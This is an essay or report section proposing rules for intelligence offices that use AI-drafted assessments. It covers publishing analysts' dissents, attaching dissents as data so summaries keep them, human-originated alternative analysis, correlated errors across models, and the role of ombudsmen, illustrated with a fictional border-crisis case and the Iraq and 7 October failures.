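The rule can set its threshold using the test for a substantial difference proposed earlier, which combines the gap between the two judgments, the consequences of an error for the reader, and evidence missing from the draft. Letting the product owner decide would be simpler and would allow for unusual cases, but the dissent challenges the product owner's own judgment.

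A product owner can also manipulate a fixed test. Suppose they change the main judgment from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" just before publication. The analyst's "likely" is now only one term away, so the difference may no longer count as large. The office should therefore measure the gap from the term in the first circulated draft. If new evidence has persuaded the product owner, they can say so, and the analyst can decide whether to withdraw the dissent.

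A test based only on probabilities would have excluded INR's dissent, which offered no rival date or probability for an Iraqi bomb. INR objected that the evidence did not support the majority's claim. Analysts should be able to dissent on that ground if they identify the claim and explain what support it lacks. This matters with model drafts, which can include a precise likelihood based on thin evidence.

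### Where the dissent goes and whose name is on it

Putting dissents at the end keeps the main message clear and gives the dissenter room to argue. INR needed two long paragraphs, which would have interrupted the key judgments. But a reader in a hurry may never reach the end, and anyone who copies the opening paragraph gets a reference to the dissent without the dissent itself. The Energy Department's dissent is a single sentence in the bullet point on the tubes, so anyone who quotes the whole bullet point includes it.

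Placing the dissent beside the judgment also makes software less likely to miss it. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section, at least in some fields. The test covered only one model and a small set of journals, but a tool that reads only the key judgments will miss a dissent in an annex. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that a machine summary may under-represent speakers because of when they spoke in a debate. The sensible compromise is to put one sentence beside the judgment, giving the dissent's likelihood term and main reason, and the full argument at the end.

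Naming the dissenter helps readers decide how much weight to give the view. An official would treat a doubt about centrifuges differently if it came from a centrifuge engineer. Names also discourage careless objections. But a name exposes an analyst to retaliation, and readers may judge the person's rank instead of the argument. When one analyst dissents, the published text should give the analyst's post, such as "the office's senior border analyst", and the file should include the name. In a small office the post identifies the person anyway, so the analyst should be able to choose a broader description.

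### The product owner's answer

Printing a dissent without a reply leaves the reader to settle the dispute, often with less time and expertise than the office had. The Iraq estimate gives INR's reasons for doubting the centrifuge theory, but the released key judgments contain no direct answer to them. A short reply would have shown whether the majority had a good explanation for the way Iraq tested the tubes.

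The product owner should therefore answer every published dissent in writing, addressing the dissenter's main reason and stating what evidence would change the product owner's mind. The product owner has to write the answer personally, because this tests whether anyone in the office can defend "unlikely" without relying on the draft. A model could produce a fluent rebuttal in seconds, but if the same model wrote the disputed judgment, the reader would be getting that model's assessment twice.

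The objection to this duty is that it can cause delay. A product owner who has to answer may hold back an urgent warning, or press the analyst to withdraw the dissent so that the product can go out. A word limit helps with the first problem. For the second, the dissent should go out on time even if the answer isn't ready, with a note that an answer will follow, so that the product owner gains nothing by delaying.

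### Saying that a model wrote the first version

The best evidence on how officials react to AI-derived findings comes from a British study, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024). The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which produces assessments for the British government, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned it from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute. The study drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people and an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed a fictional threat to an election, using invented results from a machine-learning classifier.

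The officials examined the AI's findings much more closely than they normally examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for high-stakes action. A few asked how the models had been trained. Those with expertise led the discussion, and the technical detail left others out of parts of it. One official felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision.

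Hughes and colleagues recommend a main text that anyone can understand, with technical information available on request. They also want official guidance on when to tell decision-makers that AI was used. Their participants generally thought analysts would rarely need to disclose more than the use of AI in a finished assessment, because analysts remain responsible for checking the AI's output. Some feared that details about a tool would lead readers to give it too much weight and ignore other sources.

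That is a fair argument against describing every use of AI, but it is weaker when an analyst disputes a judgment that a model wrote, because the dispute may be about whether anyone checked the output properly. The reader also needs to know where the judgment came from, because colleagues who approve a shared draft have not independently confirmed the judgment.

Disclosure could also mislead in the dissenter's favour. Officials as cautious as those in the exercise might dismiss a sound judgment merely because an AI wrote it first. That caution may have faded since 2024, as Hughes and colleagues expected it would once AI became familiar. The rule should allow for both reactions by requiring the disclosure to include the human support for a judgment along with its origin. "An AI system wrote the first version of this judgment" is much more informative if a second clause adds that three of five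 analysts chose the same term before they saw the AI's version.

### When software summarises the assessment

In the earlier example, an AI assistant that merges five elements' assessments leaves out the one analyst's dissent. People made comparable changes to the Iraq estimate within three days. Language models now summarise far more text, and several studies have measured what the models' summaries lose.

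*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarize public opinions about policy and technology. For two of the questions, it collected 1,000 opinions each and asked respondents whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. A separately trained model scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion. People who considered themselves in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes life. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 to 0.002. The 0.08 gap is slightly larger than the 0.07 difference in overall quality between the best and worst of the 18 models.

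The minority opinions often contained phrases such as "I'm not sure", which may have made them easier to overlook. If that is right, a dissent that opens with a clear likelihood term is less likely to be overlooked than one that opens with apologies. The scoring model agreed only moderately with human raters, so the direction of the gap is better established than its size.

A summary can also keep a claim but drop its limits. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. They looked for changes such as turning a result about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. For full medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Three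 models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broadly they generalised, so the risk depends partly on which model an agency uses.

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the loss of hedging when models rewrite text, which is the loss most likely to affect estimative language. Five models rewrote sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and the study checked whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. When models rewrote scientific findings as news, certainty changed in 44% to 75% of cases. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse in the medical texts, where one Claude model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after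 one paraphrase and 40% after five.

Using larger models did not reliably fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 still changed the certainty of 56% of the news rewrites, and GPT-5.4 changed 46%. The rate was much lower for whole radiology reports, at 2% to 5% of the sentences that could be matched. Another model judged the changes in all these tests. It tracked the average human opinion better than a typical individual did, but people often disagreed about which of two sentences sounded more certain. Assessments that follow ICD 203 may fare better than science news, because software can check whether a term such as "unlikely" has been changed.

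Small losses at each step add up. If, to take a made-up figure, each of three successive summaries has a 90% chance of keeping a dissent, the dissent reaches the last reader only about 73% of the time.

Instructing models to be careful has had mixed results. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. When Belem and colleagues added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, changes in certainty in the news rewrites fell from 64% but were still common, at 42%. The remaining changes raised and lowered certainty about equally often. Making a model's output less random reduced overgeneralisation in one study but increased changes in certainty in the other.

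Explicitly asking a model for disagreement works better than asking for an ordinary summary. *The Rashomon Wikipedia* (2026) found that ordinary summaries of conflicting historical accounts presented a consensus that didn't exist, whereas prompting the model to preserve conflict improved attribution and kept more of the disagreement. For example, if one account gives 15,000 casualties and another gives 1,500, an average represents neither account.

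Models may also be changing the texts that people write. *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed about as common. This drop is consistent with AI-assisted writing but does not prove that AI caused it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that models rated broad scientific claims more highly than the public or scientists did, which might explain why models write so many of them.

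### Sending the dissent along as data

A summariser is less likely to lose a disagreement if it does not have to find the disagreement in the prose. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. Its system listed each critic's views of the plot, the acting and so on, combined them by a fixed formula, and only then asked a language model to write the summary.

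Separating these steps helped weak models most. On a ten-point scale for preserving contrasts between critics, a small LLaMA model scored 1.2 when it reconciled the reviews itself and 6.4 when the formula had already done so. GPT-5 did worse with the formula, dropping from 6.7 to 5.1, so the formula makes quality more consistent across models but does not produce the best possible summary.

An intelligence agency should copy this method's step of recording the positions as fixed data before a model writes anything, but it should keep dissenting positions separate instead of combining them. The formula looks for a compromise that conflicts as little as possible with all the critics, which suits a film's overall rating. Applied to the border, it could produce the "roughly even chance" that nobody in the office believes.

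This proposal would give every key judgment an identifying code and a small record. The record would hold the main judgment's likelihood term, the dissenter's likelihood term and post, the one-sentence dissent, its classification, and a link to the full text. An AI tool that used the judgment in a summary or an answer would also have to fetch the record. The software would then print the dissent word for word, outside the model's own text. A simple check would compare the likelihood terms in the summary with those in the record and block any summary that changed them.

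Classification markings already attach to individual portions of a document in a similar way. The U.S. Code requires the director to issue guidance on standard formats for intelligence products, in appropriate cases, and to require more use of portion markings. So ODNI could probably introduce an attached record under its existing powers.

The record would still be lost when an official repeats a judgment from memory, retypes it, or pastes it into a system outside the agency. Secrecy is a harder problem, because the dissent may rest on an intercept that some readers are not cleared to see. The dissenter should write a second version for those readers that omits the source but keeps the likelihood term. A sentence such as "One analyst judges an attack likely, for reasons available at a higher classification" is unsatisfying, but it's better than letting readers think the analysts agreed.

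### Clutter and hedging

Busy officials may reasonably object that easier dissent will fill assessments with minor quarrels. In the invented office described earlier, analysts objected to 85 of 1,000 judgments before deference grew. If every objection qualified for publication, an official who read ten key judgments a day would see a dissent on most days, though fewer than one a day on average. Each would add a sentence to the main text. The test for a substantial difference would remove some of them, and analysts with the same objection would share a single dissent.

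The more serious worry is that dissent will make everyone vaguer. An analyst could object to every reassuring judgment in order to claim, after any disaster, to have predicted it. The product owner could soften the main judgment until nobody disagreed with it. ICD 203's eighth standard already tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", and the dissent rule can enforce this for both dissenters and product owners. A dissenter who disputes the likelihood must choose a term from the scale, so "we cannot rule out an attack" would not qualify. The product owner must not publish a compromise term unless someone in the office believes it is the right one.

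With those limits, dissent should reduce hedging. A product owner who needs everyone's agreement has to use wording vague enough to cover both "likely" and "unlikely". Publishing the disagreement lets them state the main judgment plainly. In 2002, the Energy Department put its dissent on the tubes in a bracketed sentence, which showed readers exactly where the department differed and left the majority's claim as strong as the majority wanted.

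### A draft clause

The following clause is a proposal and is not in force anywhere. A single agency could adopt it without waiting for ODNI, because ICD 203 lets agencies write supplementary standards for their own missions.

1. An element, a team or an individual analyst may dissent from a key judgment, whether a person or an AI system first wrote it. An individual must have worked on the question and recorded a judgment before reading the draft. An AI system may not dissent.
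2. The product owner must publish a dissent that passes the test for a substantial difference, measured from the first draft circulated.
3. An analyst may also dissent because the evidence does not support a key judgment. The analyst must then identify the claim and the missing support, but need not offer another probability.
4. One sentence stating the dissent must appear directly after the judgment. Up to 150 words of reasons must appear at the end of the key judgments.
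5. The text must identify an individual dissenter by post, or by a broader description if the dissenter prefers.
6. The product owner must answer the dissent personally, in no more than 100 words, and without using an AI system to write the answer. A late answer does not delay the dissent.
7. If an AI system wrote the first version of the disputed judgment, the text must say so and state how many analysts had independently reached the same judgment. The office may leave out the number if it would reveal a sealed entry.
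8. A judgment that an AI system first wrote does not become the analytic line until a named person has written down the reasons for it.
9. The dissent must accompany the judgment as attached data in every summary, extract and automated answer.

The exception in the first paragraph will need care. The product owner should be able to waive the requirement for a prior judgment, because an analyst who joins late with a decisive report may already have read the draft. Under the eighth paragraph, an analyst who writes "likely" has no more to explain than the office does until someone has defended the model's "unlikely" in writing, because there is no established line to depart from before then.

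### The written dissent in the border case

Suppose the product owner accepts the model's 30% and the border analyst stays at 60%. Under the clause, the key judgment would read:

> An attack across the disputed border within 60 days is unlikely (about 30%). We have moderate confidence in the basis for this judgment. An AI system wrote the first version, and three of the five analysts who recorded a view before reading it also chose "unlikely". The office's senior border analyst dissents and judges an attack likely (about 60%), because the neighbouring state has moved field hospitals forward.

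The analyst's reasons would follow at the end of the key judgments:

> An intercept shows field hospitals moving towards the border, and earlier exercises did not involve them. The AI system that drafted the key judgment could not open the file with this intercept. I lowered my estimate slightly because most past mobilisations of this size ended without an attack, but that record does not explain the hospitals. I have moderate confidence in my evidence, which is mainly one good intercept and one agent with a mixed record. I would lower my estimate if the hospitals withdrew, or if we learned that earlier exercises had included them.

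The product owner would reply:

> I have read the intercept and accept that the hospitals are moving. The intercept does not show whether they have the staff and blood supplies they would need to support an attack, so I give more weight to the record of past mobilisations. I have asked for new imagery and will revise this judgment if it shows that the hospitals are ready to receive casualties.

An official deciding whether to evacuate the embassy now knows that the office is divided, mainly over the hospitals, and that new imagery may help settle the dispute.

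## Alternative analysis when a machine can produce the alternatives

The dissent in the border case reaches readers only because one analyst disagreed. When nobody disagrees, as with Iraq's supposed chemical and biological weapons in 2002, there is no dissent to publish. American rules address this by requiring agencies to consider alternatives to their main judgments, whether or not anyone believes them. When those rules were written, a person had to think up each alternative, but a model can now write three in seconds.

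### The statute and the fourth standard

Section 1017 of the U.S. *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* requires the Director of National Intelligence to put someone in charge of ensuring that, "as appropriate", elements of the intelligence community conduct "alternative analysis" of the information and conclusions in their products. Congress noted that this is commonly called "red-team analysis", which means deliberately attacking one's own side's reasoning. Section 1019 provides for regular reviews of finished products by someone who had no direct part in producing them. Those reviews should cover whether the products include alternative analyses where appropriate.

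ODNI turned this into instructions for writers in ICD 203's fourth standard. Alternatives are particularly important under that standard when uncertainty is high, the subject is complex, or an unlikely event would have serious consequences. Products should address factors such as each alternative's assumptions, likelihood, or implications for American interests. They should also name indicators, which are developments that would make the alternative more or less likely.

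The statute concerns the work agencies do and the standard concerns what appears in the written assessment, but neither requires a person to think of an alternative or examine one. A model can write the alternatives without anyone doing the analysis. In the border case, it might add three to its draft: the neighbour attacks to distract from unrest at home, a local commander starts a fight without orders, or the mobilisation is cover for a limited raid. Each comes with an assumption, a likelihood term and two indicators. A reviewer with a checklist would pass all three, even if nobody in the office had considered whether any of them was true.

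Analysts could always write a token alternative, and some surely did under deadline. But a policymaker who reads three well-argued possibilities, each marked "very unlikely", will reasonably assume that the office considered and rejected them.

### McMahon's criteria for AI tools

McMahon (2024) asked early on, in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, whether AI could meet these standards. McMahon, a US government intelligence analyst then on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, set out criteria for an experiment on the fourth standard and the third, which requires products to separate intelligence from assumptions and judgments. He did not report running the experiment.

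Under his criteria, a tool would have to cite its sources, quote records exactly, and separate facts from characterisations. If a surveillance team saw a driver run red lights and go the wrong way up a one-way street, the tool should report those facts before suggesting that the driver was trying to lose the team. Its alternatives would have to be plausible, with their assumptions stated and an explanation of why each was less persuasive than the main judgment.

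Current models can write text in that form, so meeting the criteria no longer shows that anyone has thought the alternative through. McMahon warned that it might become hard to tell what a tool suggests from what an analyst thinks, and proposed adding to ICD 203 that analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment". He also wanted a standing working group on AI and analytic standards.

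ODNI does not appear to have adopted McMahon's wording, and the version of ICD 203 available in May 2025 does not mention AI. ODNI's newer rules include a December 2024 standard that covers citing AI tools and ICD 505, which lets staff reject what those tools produce, but neither specifies who must think of the alternatives. The CIA has announced AI that will help draft key judgments. McMahon had found the implications of that use harder to predict than those of data processing.

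### Arguments that nobody believes

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested whether an argument loses its effect when the person making it doesn't believe it. In an experiment described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant joined a group discussion about how much compensation to award in a case. The experimenters had scripted everyone else's arguments. Two of the others always agreed with the participant that the award should be low. In some groups, a third person argued for a high award, either sincerely or as a *devil's advocate*, someone the experimenter had asked to argue the other side. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made the same arguments.

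Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that an earlier comparison of this kind suggested that a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to find more support for their original view. The 2001 study counted and graded the solutions that groups produced, and varied whether the group knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Sincere dissent worked better than every version of the devil's advocate role.

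In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth's explanation is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. The same presumably applies to a model that will defend any position on request, though these experiments did not test one.

In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate, and others used dialectical inquiry, in which a plan is debated against a rival built on opposite assumptions. The groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer. This result does not conflict with Nemeth's, because the study compared two formal exercises. It suggests that an office could still use assigned criticism, and perhaps a model's, to expose the assumptions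 behind a judgment.

### The Israeli review unit

After the surprise attack that began the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israeli military intelligence set up a permanent team to challenge its own assessments. An official inquiry, the Agranat Commission, had recommended the change. The team is known as Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged the prevailing view before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a Channel 12 report that he warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of those warnings went to all senior decision-makers in the army and the government, so the unit had produced an important alternative and sent it to the right people.

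By then the unit had little influence. It had shrunk to a handful of staff, according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*. Bar (2024), in *7 October*, adds that its commander's rank had fallen and that it had lost its relevance. Senior officers may have discounted its warnings partly because its job was to disagree. That explanation would fit Nemeth's results, but the published accounts do not establish it.

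Sincere dissent also failed. A paper from IDA, an American defence research institute, quotes a sergeant in Israeli signals intelligence who warned superiors that Hamas's attack plan was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to such warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

The Jerusalem Post reports that the Israeli military's own investigations concluded that the main failure was not considering that Hamas might try a mass invasion. This favours machine-made alternatives, because a model asked for every way Hamas might attack would probably have listed a mass invasion. But the sergeant had already shown senior officers an attack plan, and they dismissed it. A longer list would have helped only if someone with authority had been required to investigate what was on it.

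### AI devil's advocates in groups

In recent experiments, AI has helped groups in some ways but not in others. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gain. In its experiment, 138 groups of three people tried to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Each member knew some facts the others lacked, and the group could identify the best candidate only by combining them.

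In two-thirds of the groups, an AI watched the chat and could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate when the group agreed too quickly. It did not know the candidates' ratings. Groups with the AI agreed on the right candidate 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it. The rate was the same whether the AI wrote to everyone or to each member privately. When it wrote to everyone, members revealed an average of 2.3 privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without AI.

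Córdova and colleagues tested all three interventions together, so nobody can tell how much the devil's advocate contributed. The result is still encouraging for an office where one analyst has read an intercept that the others haven't. However, the AI also made groups more likely to agree unanimously, which helps when there is a right answer to find but less clearly when the evidence supports two views. The groups were also made up of strangers, with no boss among them.

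Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, added a hierarchy. Each of their 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", whose task materials led them to prefer a different option from the seniors. The seniors would decide whether the junior earned a bonus. Every group made one decision without AI and another with one of two AI systems. One system posted its own counterarguments. The other did the same but also let the junior send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own.

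| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall experience of the decision | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |

Juniors were happier when the AI made its own arguments, and one said it made them feel less alone in disagreeing. The relay system, which presented juniors' arguments as the AI's to protect them, reduced their *psychological safety*, the sense that one can speak up without being punished. Several saw the group ignore their argument because it appeared to come from a machine. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Across the experiment, groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80% of the time. With only 24 juniors the ratings are imprecise, and *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), which tested a similar AI devil's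 advocate, found a rise in juniors' psychological safety too small to be significant. Even so, agencies should not present an analyst's dissent as a model's alternative to protect the analyst.

A machine's disagreement can also make people keep their first answer whether or not it is right. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, when three AIs unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants who had started with the right one kept it 21% to 42% of the time, depending on the task. When one of the three AIs disagreed, they kept it 60% to 75% of the time. But participants who had started with a wrong answer also became less likely to change it. They adopted the right answer 54% to 90% of the time when the panel was unanimous, and only 31% to 46% of the time when it was divided. Overall, people who had first disagreed with the AIs did no better when the panel was divided. A machine-made alternative might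 therefore help the border analyst stand by "likely", but it would help a colleague who was wrong just as much.

### Two models with overlapping errors

Pfaff's call for using several models together with human judgment suggests another source of alternatives. The agency could give the border evidence to a model from another company, which might produce a different assessment. The second model would add less if both models often made the same mistakes.

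Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the chance that both accept a given false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose each of two models wrongly accepts 20% of false claims. Out of 1,000 false claims, both would accept 40 if their errors were unrelated. At a correlation of 0.36, which Gorbett and colleagues measured between models of the same family, both would accept about 98. Switching to a model from a different family lowered the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the number only to about 82. Halving each model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would reduce it to about 42.

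Their measurements across 15 openly available models were even less favourable. Pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when measured by a second method, which reads the models' internal activity. An agency should therefore choose a second model mainly for its accuracy and only secondarily for who made it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In one dataset, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection chose the same answer on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that four models from two companies all failed on six of 46 hard science questions, though that sample is very small.

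Even dozens of models can all fail on the same questions. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. On those problems, even a perfect judge choosing among the 67 answers could not have found the right one. Chen concludes that any gains from combining models come from models that fail on different questions.

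These tests used questions with known answers, and newer models may fail less often. But a second model of any design will share the errors that come from evidence neither model can access. If neither can open the file with the field hospital intercept, neither can offer an alternative based on it.

### Four ways to revise the requirement

The simplest change would be to require at least one alternative from a person. The locked form on which analysts record a first judgment could also ask, "If you are wrong, what is the most likely reason?" Analysts would spend a few minutes answering before they read the draft, so the model could not supply the idea. This would help even when everyone agrees, because five analysts who all think an attack is unlikely may each see a different way they could be wrong. But a human author is not enough, since the devil's advocates in Nemeth's experiments were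 people too. The form should also ask how likely the alternative is and whether the analyst would defend it.

A separate team that has not seen the model's draft would be more independent. Berger and colleagues attribute the advantage of blind comparison to people's difficulty in telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice, so the team should not simply be given the draft to criticize. Nor should the team put the question to the same model, because it may then reproduce the draft without having read it. A separate team takes days of expert time, and it can decline once the memory of a disaster fades, as the Israeli unit did. It is worth the time for major estimates and warnings of war if the team has a senior head and the product owner has to answer its findings in writing.

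Giving the same evidence to a different model takes far fewer resources and would sometimes expose a careless inference. But it is a weak requirement, because the second model may repeat the first one's errors and will have the same gaps in evidence, and there is still no person who backs its alternative. An office would learn more by changing what the second model receives. It could supply the intercept on a system cleared to hold it, or tell the model to assume that the neighbour planted the reassuring reports.

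The last option is for a person to decide which alternative would be most dangerous if true. A model could help by suggesting 20 ways the border crisis might develop. An analyst who knows that an official is deciding whether to evacuate an embassy could then pick the one that would do that official the most harm. The choice takes little time, and it cannot be a mere formality if the analyst must also find out whether the chosen possibility is happening. However, analysts may choose the most frightening possibility every time, or the list may omit the real danger.

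The first and last options work well together, because one brings in what analysts know and the other puts the model's list to use. The following wording is a proposal and is not in force:

1. Before reading a model draft, each analyst records the most likely way their own judgment could be wrong, with a probability.
2. A product whose key judgments an AI system drafted must include at least one alternative that a person proposed and is willing to defend.
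3. Beside each alternative, the product must state whether an analyst considers it a serious possibility or whether an AI system suggested it and no analyst has adopted it.
4. A named person must choose the alternative that would be most dangerous if true, state the earliest sign of it, and assign someone to look for that sign.
5. For major estimates and warnings of war, a separate team must assess the question without seeing the draft or using the model that wrote it.
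6. Offices may use additional models, but their output does not satisfy the second or fifth paragraph.

If nobody can honestly defend an alternative, whoever prepares the product should say so in it instead of inventing a defender. If an analyst thinks an alternative is more likely than the main judgment, it is a dissent and belongs beside that judgment under the dissent rule.

### Two alternatives in the border case

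In this invented example, the main judgment is that the neighbour is mobilising to pressure the other state and is unlikely to attack. The model offers one alternative explanation, and the office's logistics analyst, who agrees that an attack is unlikely, offers another.

| | From the model | From the logistics analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative | The mobilisation is cover for a limited raid on a border post | The neighbour expects to be attacked and is preparing to defend itself |
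| Likelihood | Very unlikely (15%) | Unlikely (25%) |
| Main assumption | Its leaders think a short raid would go unpunished | Its leaders mistook the other state's recent exercise for preparations to invade |
| Supporting evidence | Two newspaper reports and the record of past mobilisations | The intercept places the field hospitals in towns behind the neighbour's defensive line |
| Contrary evidence | No unusual activity near the post | An agent reports an order to attack |
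| Indicators | Bridging equipment moves forward; the army cancels leave | Engineers lay mines and prepare bridges for demolition |
| Implication for the reader | A raid could come with little warning | Evacuating the embassy could convince the neighbour that an invasion is coming |

Both versions would satisfy the fourth standard, and the model's is written well enough that a reviewer who judged only the prose could easily prefer it.

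The reviewer should instead spend ten minutes with the person responsible for each alternative, away from the drafting tool. The reviewer should ask which report the alternative explains better than the main judgment does, what else the person would expect to see if it were true, whether they have looked for it, and what would make them drop the idea. The logistics analyst can answer that hospitals supporting an attack would normally be further forward, that new imagery of the bridges is on order, and that they would drop the idea if the hospitals moved past the defensive line. The person who approved the model's alternative may only be able to repeat what is in the table.

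The file provides a second check by showing whether an analyst recorded the idea before opening the draft. It can't prove on its own that the idea was the analyst's, because the analyst might have taken it from another chatbot. A fluent analyst might also bluff through the interview.

A poor interview doesn't show that the model's alternative is false, and the neighbour may still be planning a raid. If the reviewer's questions lead an analyst to check imagery of the border post, and the analyst then concludes that a raid is a serious possibility, the product should present that as the analyst's view, even though the model generated it first.

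## The ombudsman's role and protection from reprisal

The rules proposed so far depend on managers applying them honestly. A product owner may refuse to publish a dissent that passes the test, or a supervisor may talk the analyst out of writing one. The analyst then needs someone outside the office to look into it, and some assurance that asking for help won't damage their career. American law provides ombudsmen to look into such problems but offers analysts much less protection from reprisal.

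### The offices that the law creates

Section 1020 of the 2004 intelligence reform act requires the Director of National Intelligence to name someone who can counsel analysts, arbitrate, make recommendations and open inquiries into "real or perceived problems of analytic tradecraft or politicization". The provision, printed in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, covers only analysts in ODNI.

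ICD 203, ODNI's directive, lets analysts in other elements go to the ODNI Analytic Ombuds after they exhaust their own agency's procedures. They can go sooner if they believe those procedures would not keep their complaint confidential. The ombuds is a senior executive who holds no other job in ODNI and operates independently, but reports to the Deputy Director for Mission Integration. Confidentiality does not cover significant misconduct or violations of law or ethics. The head of every element must also designate a person or office to respond to analysts' concerns.

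The 2004 act also provides for separate reviews of finished products, now in 50 U.S.C. 3364. Reviewers choose topics each year, read the products and may recommend improvements. The director must brief Congress on the findings by 1 February, though until 2019 the law required written reports. Reviewers who read only the finished text will not find an objection that a manager removed before publication. A 2022 law fills part of this gap by requiring a yearly report to Congress on the number and themes of complaints to the ombuds offices. As printed in the U.S. Code, that law lapses in December 2027.

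Congress gave the CIA's ombudsman more specific duties in 2020. Under the U.S. Code's *Office of the Ombudsman for Analytic Objectivity*, the ombudsman must survey the agency's staff every year and set up a complaint procedure. For each complaint about analysis, the ombudsman must take reasonable action to investigate, decide whether there was politicization, bias or lack of objectivity, and write a report that recommends a remedy. The ombudsman must also continuously monitor areas of analysis at heightened risk of these problems, to ensure that any change in the analytic line comes from sound tradecraft. Congress receives a quarterly list of the areas monitored and the methods used.

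The monitoring duty comes closest to a power over model drafts, because a new version of a model could change an analytic line without any new evidence. But the duty applies only to lines that change, so the ombudsman has no reason to look if a model keeps writing "unlikely" while contrary reports accumulate.

### Whether the posts survived the overhaul

As director of ODNI, Tulsi Gabbard cut its staff by about 40% in 2025, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *US spy agencies to be investigated over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. She resigned in 2026, and Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, made further cuts as acting director. Jay Clayton took over on 3 August.

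The CIA's office was still working in 2026, when it carried out its annual survey. The ODNI post probably survives too, but the public evidence is thin. The post appears on an organisation chart from May 2025, before the main overhaul (ODNI, 2025). It was not on ODNI's *Leadership* page in late November 2026, but neither was the chair of the National Intelligence Council, so the omission is weak evidence that the post is gone. *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, July 2026) refers to the ombudsman in the present tense. Section 1020 still requires the director to have someone in the role. There is no public information on who holds it now or how many staff they have.

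Curlee and Feinberg, a former CIA analyst and a former FBI agent, object that the ombudsman "answers to the same leadership that would apply the pressure". The reporting line supports their objection. The ombudsman reports to the head of Mission Integration, who also runs the President's Daily Brief and the National Intelligence Council, so a complaint about either concerns work that the ombudsman's own superior oversees. Pulte dismissed the previous head of Mission Integration in one of his first acts. The current head, Trent Maul, used to run analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Intelligence Online's *L'analyse se réorganise dans une ODNI en perte de vitesse* (2026) reported in October that his powers were growing.

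### A complaint about the border draft

Suppose the agency in the border case has not adopted the dissent clause. The analyst objects to "unlikely" and cites the intercept about field hospitals. The manager replies that the system has processed more reporting than anyone in the office. The manager then asks the model for a rebuttal, pastes it into the coordination record and marks the objection resolved, so the assessment goes out without the analyst's dissent.

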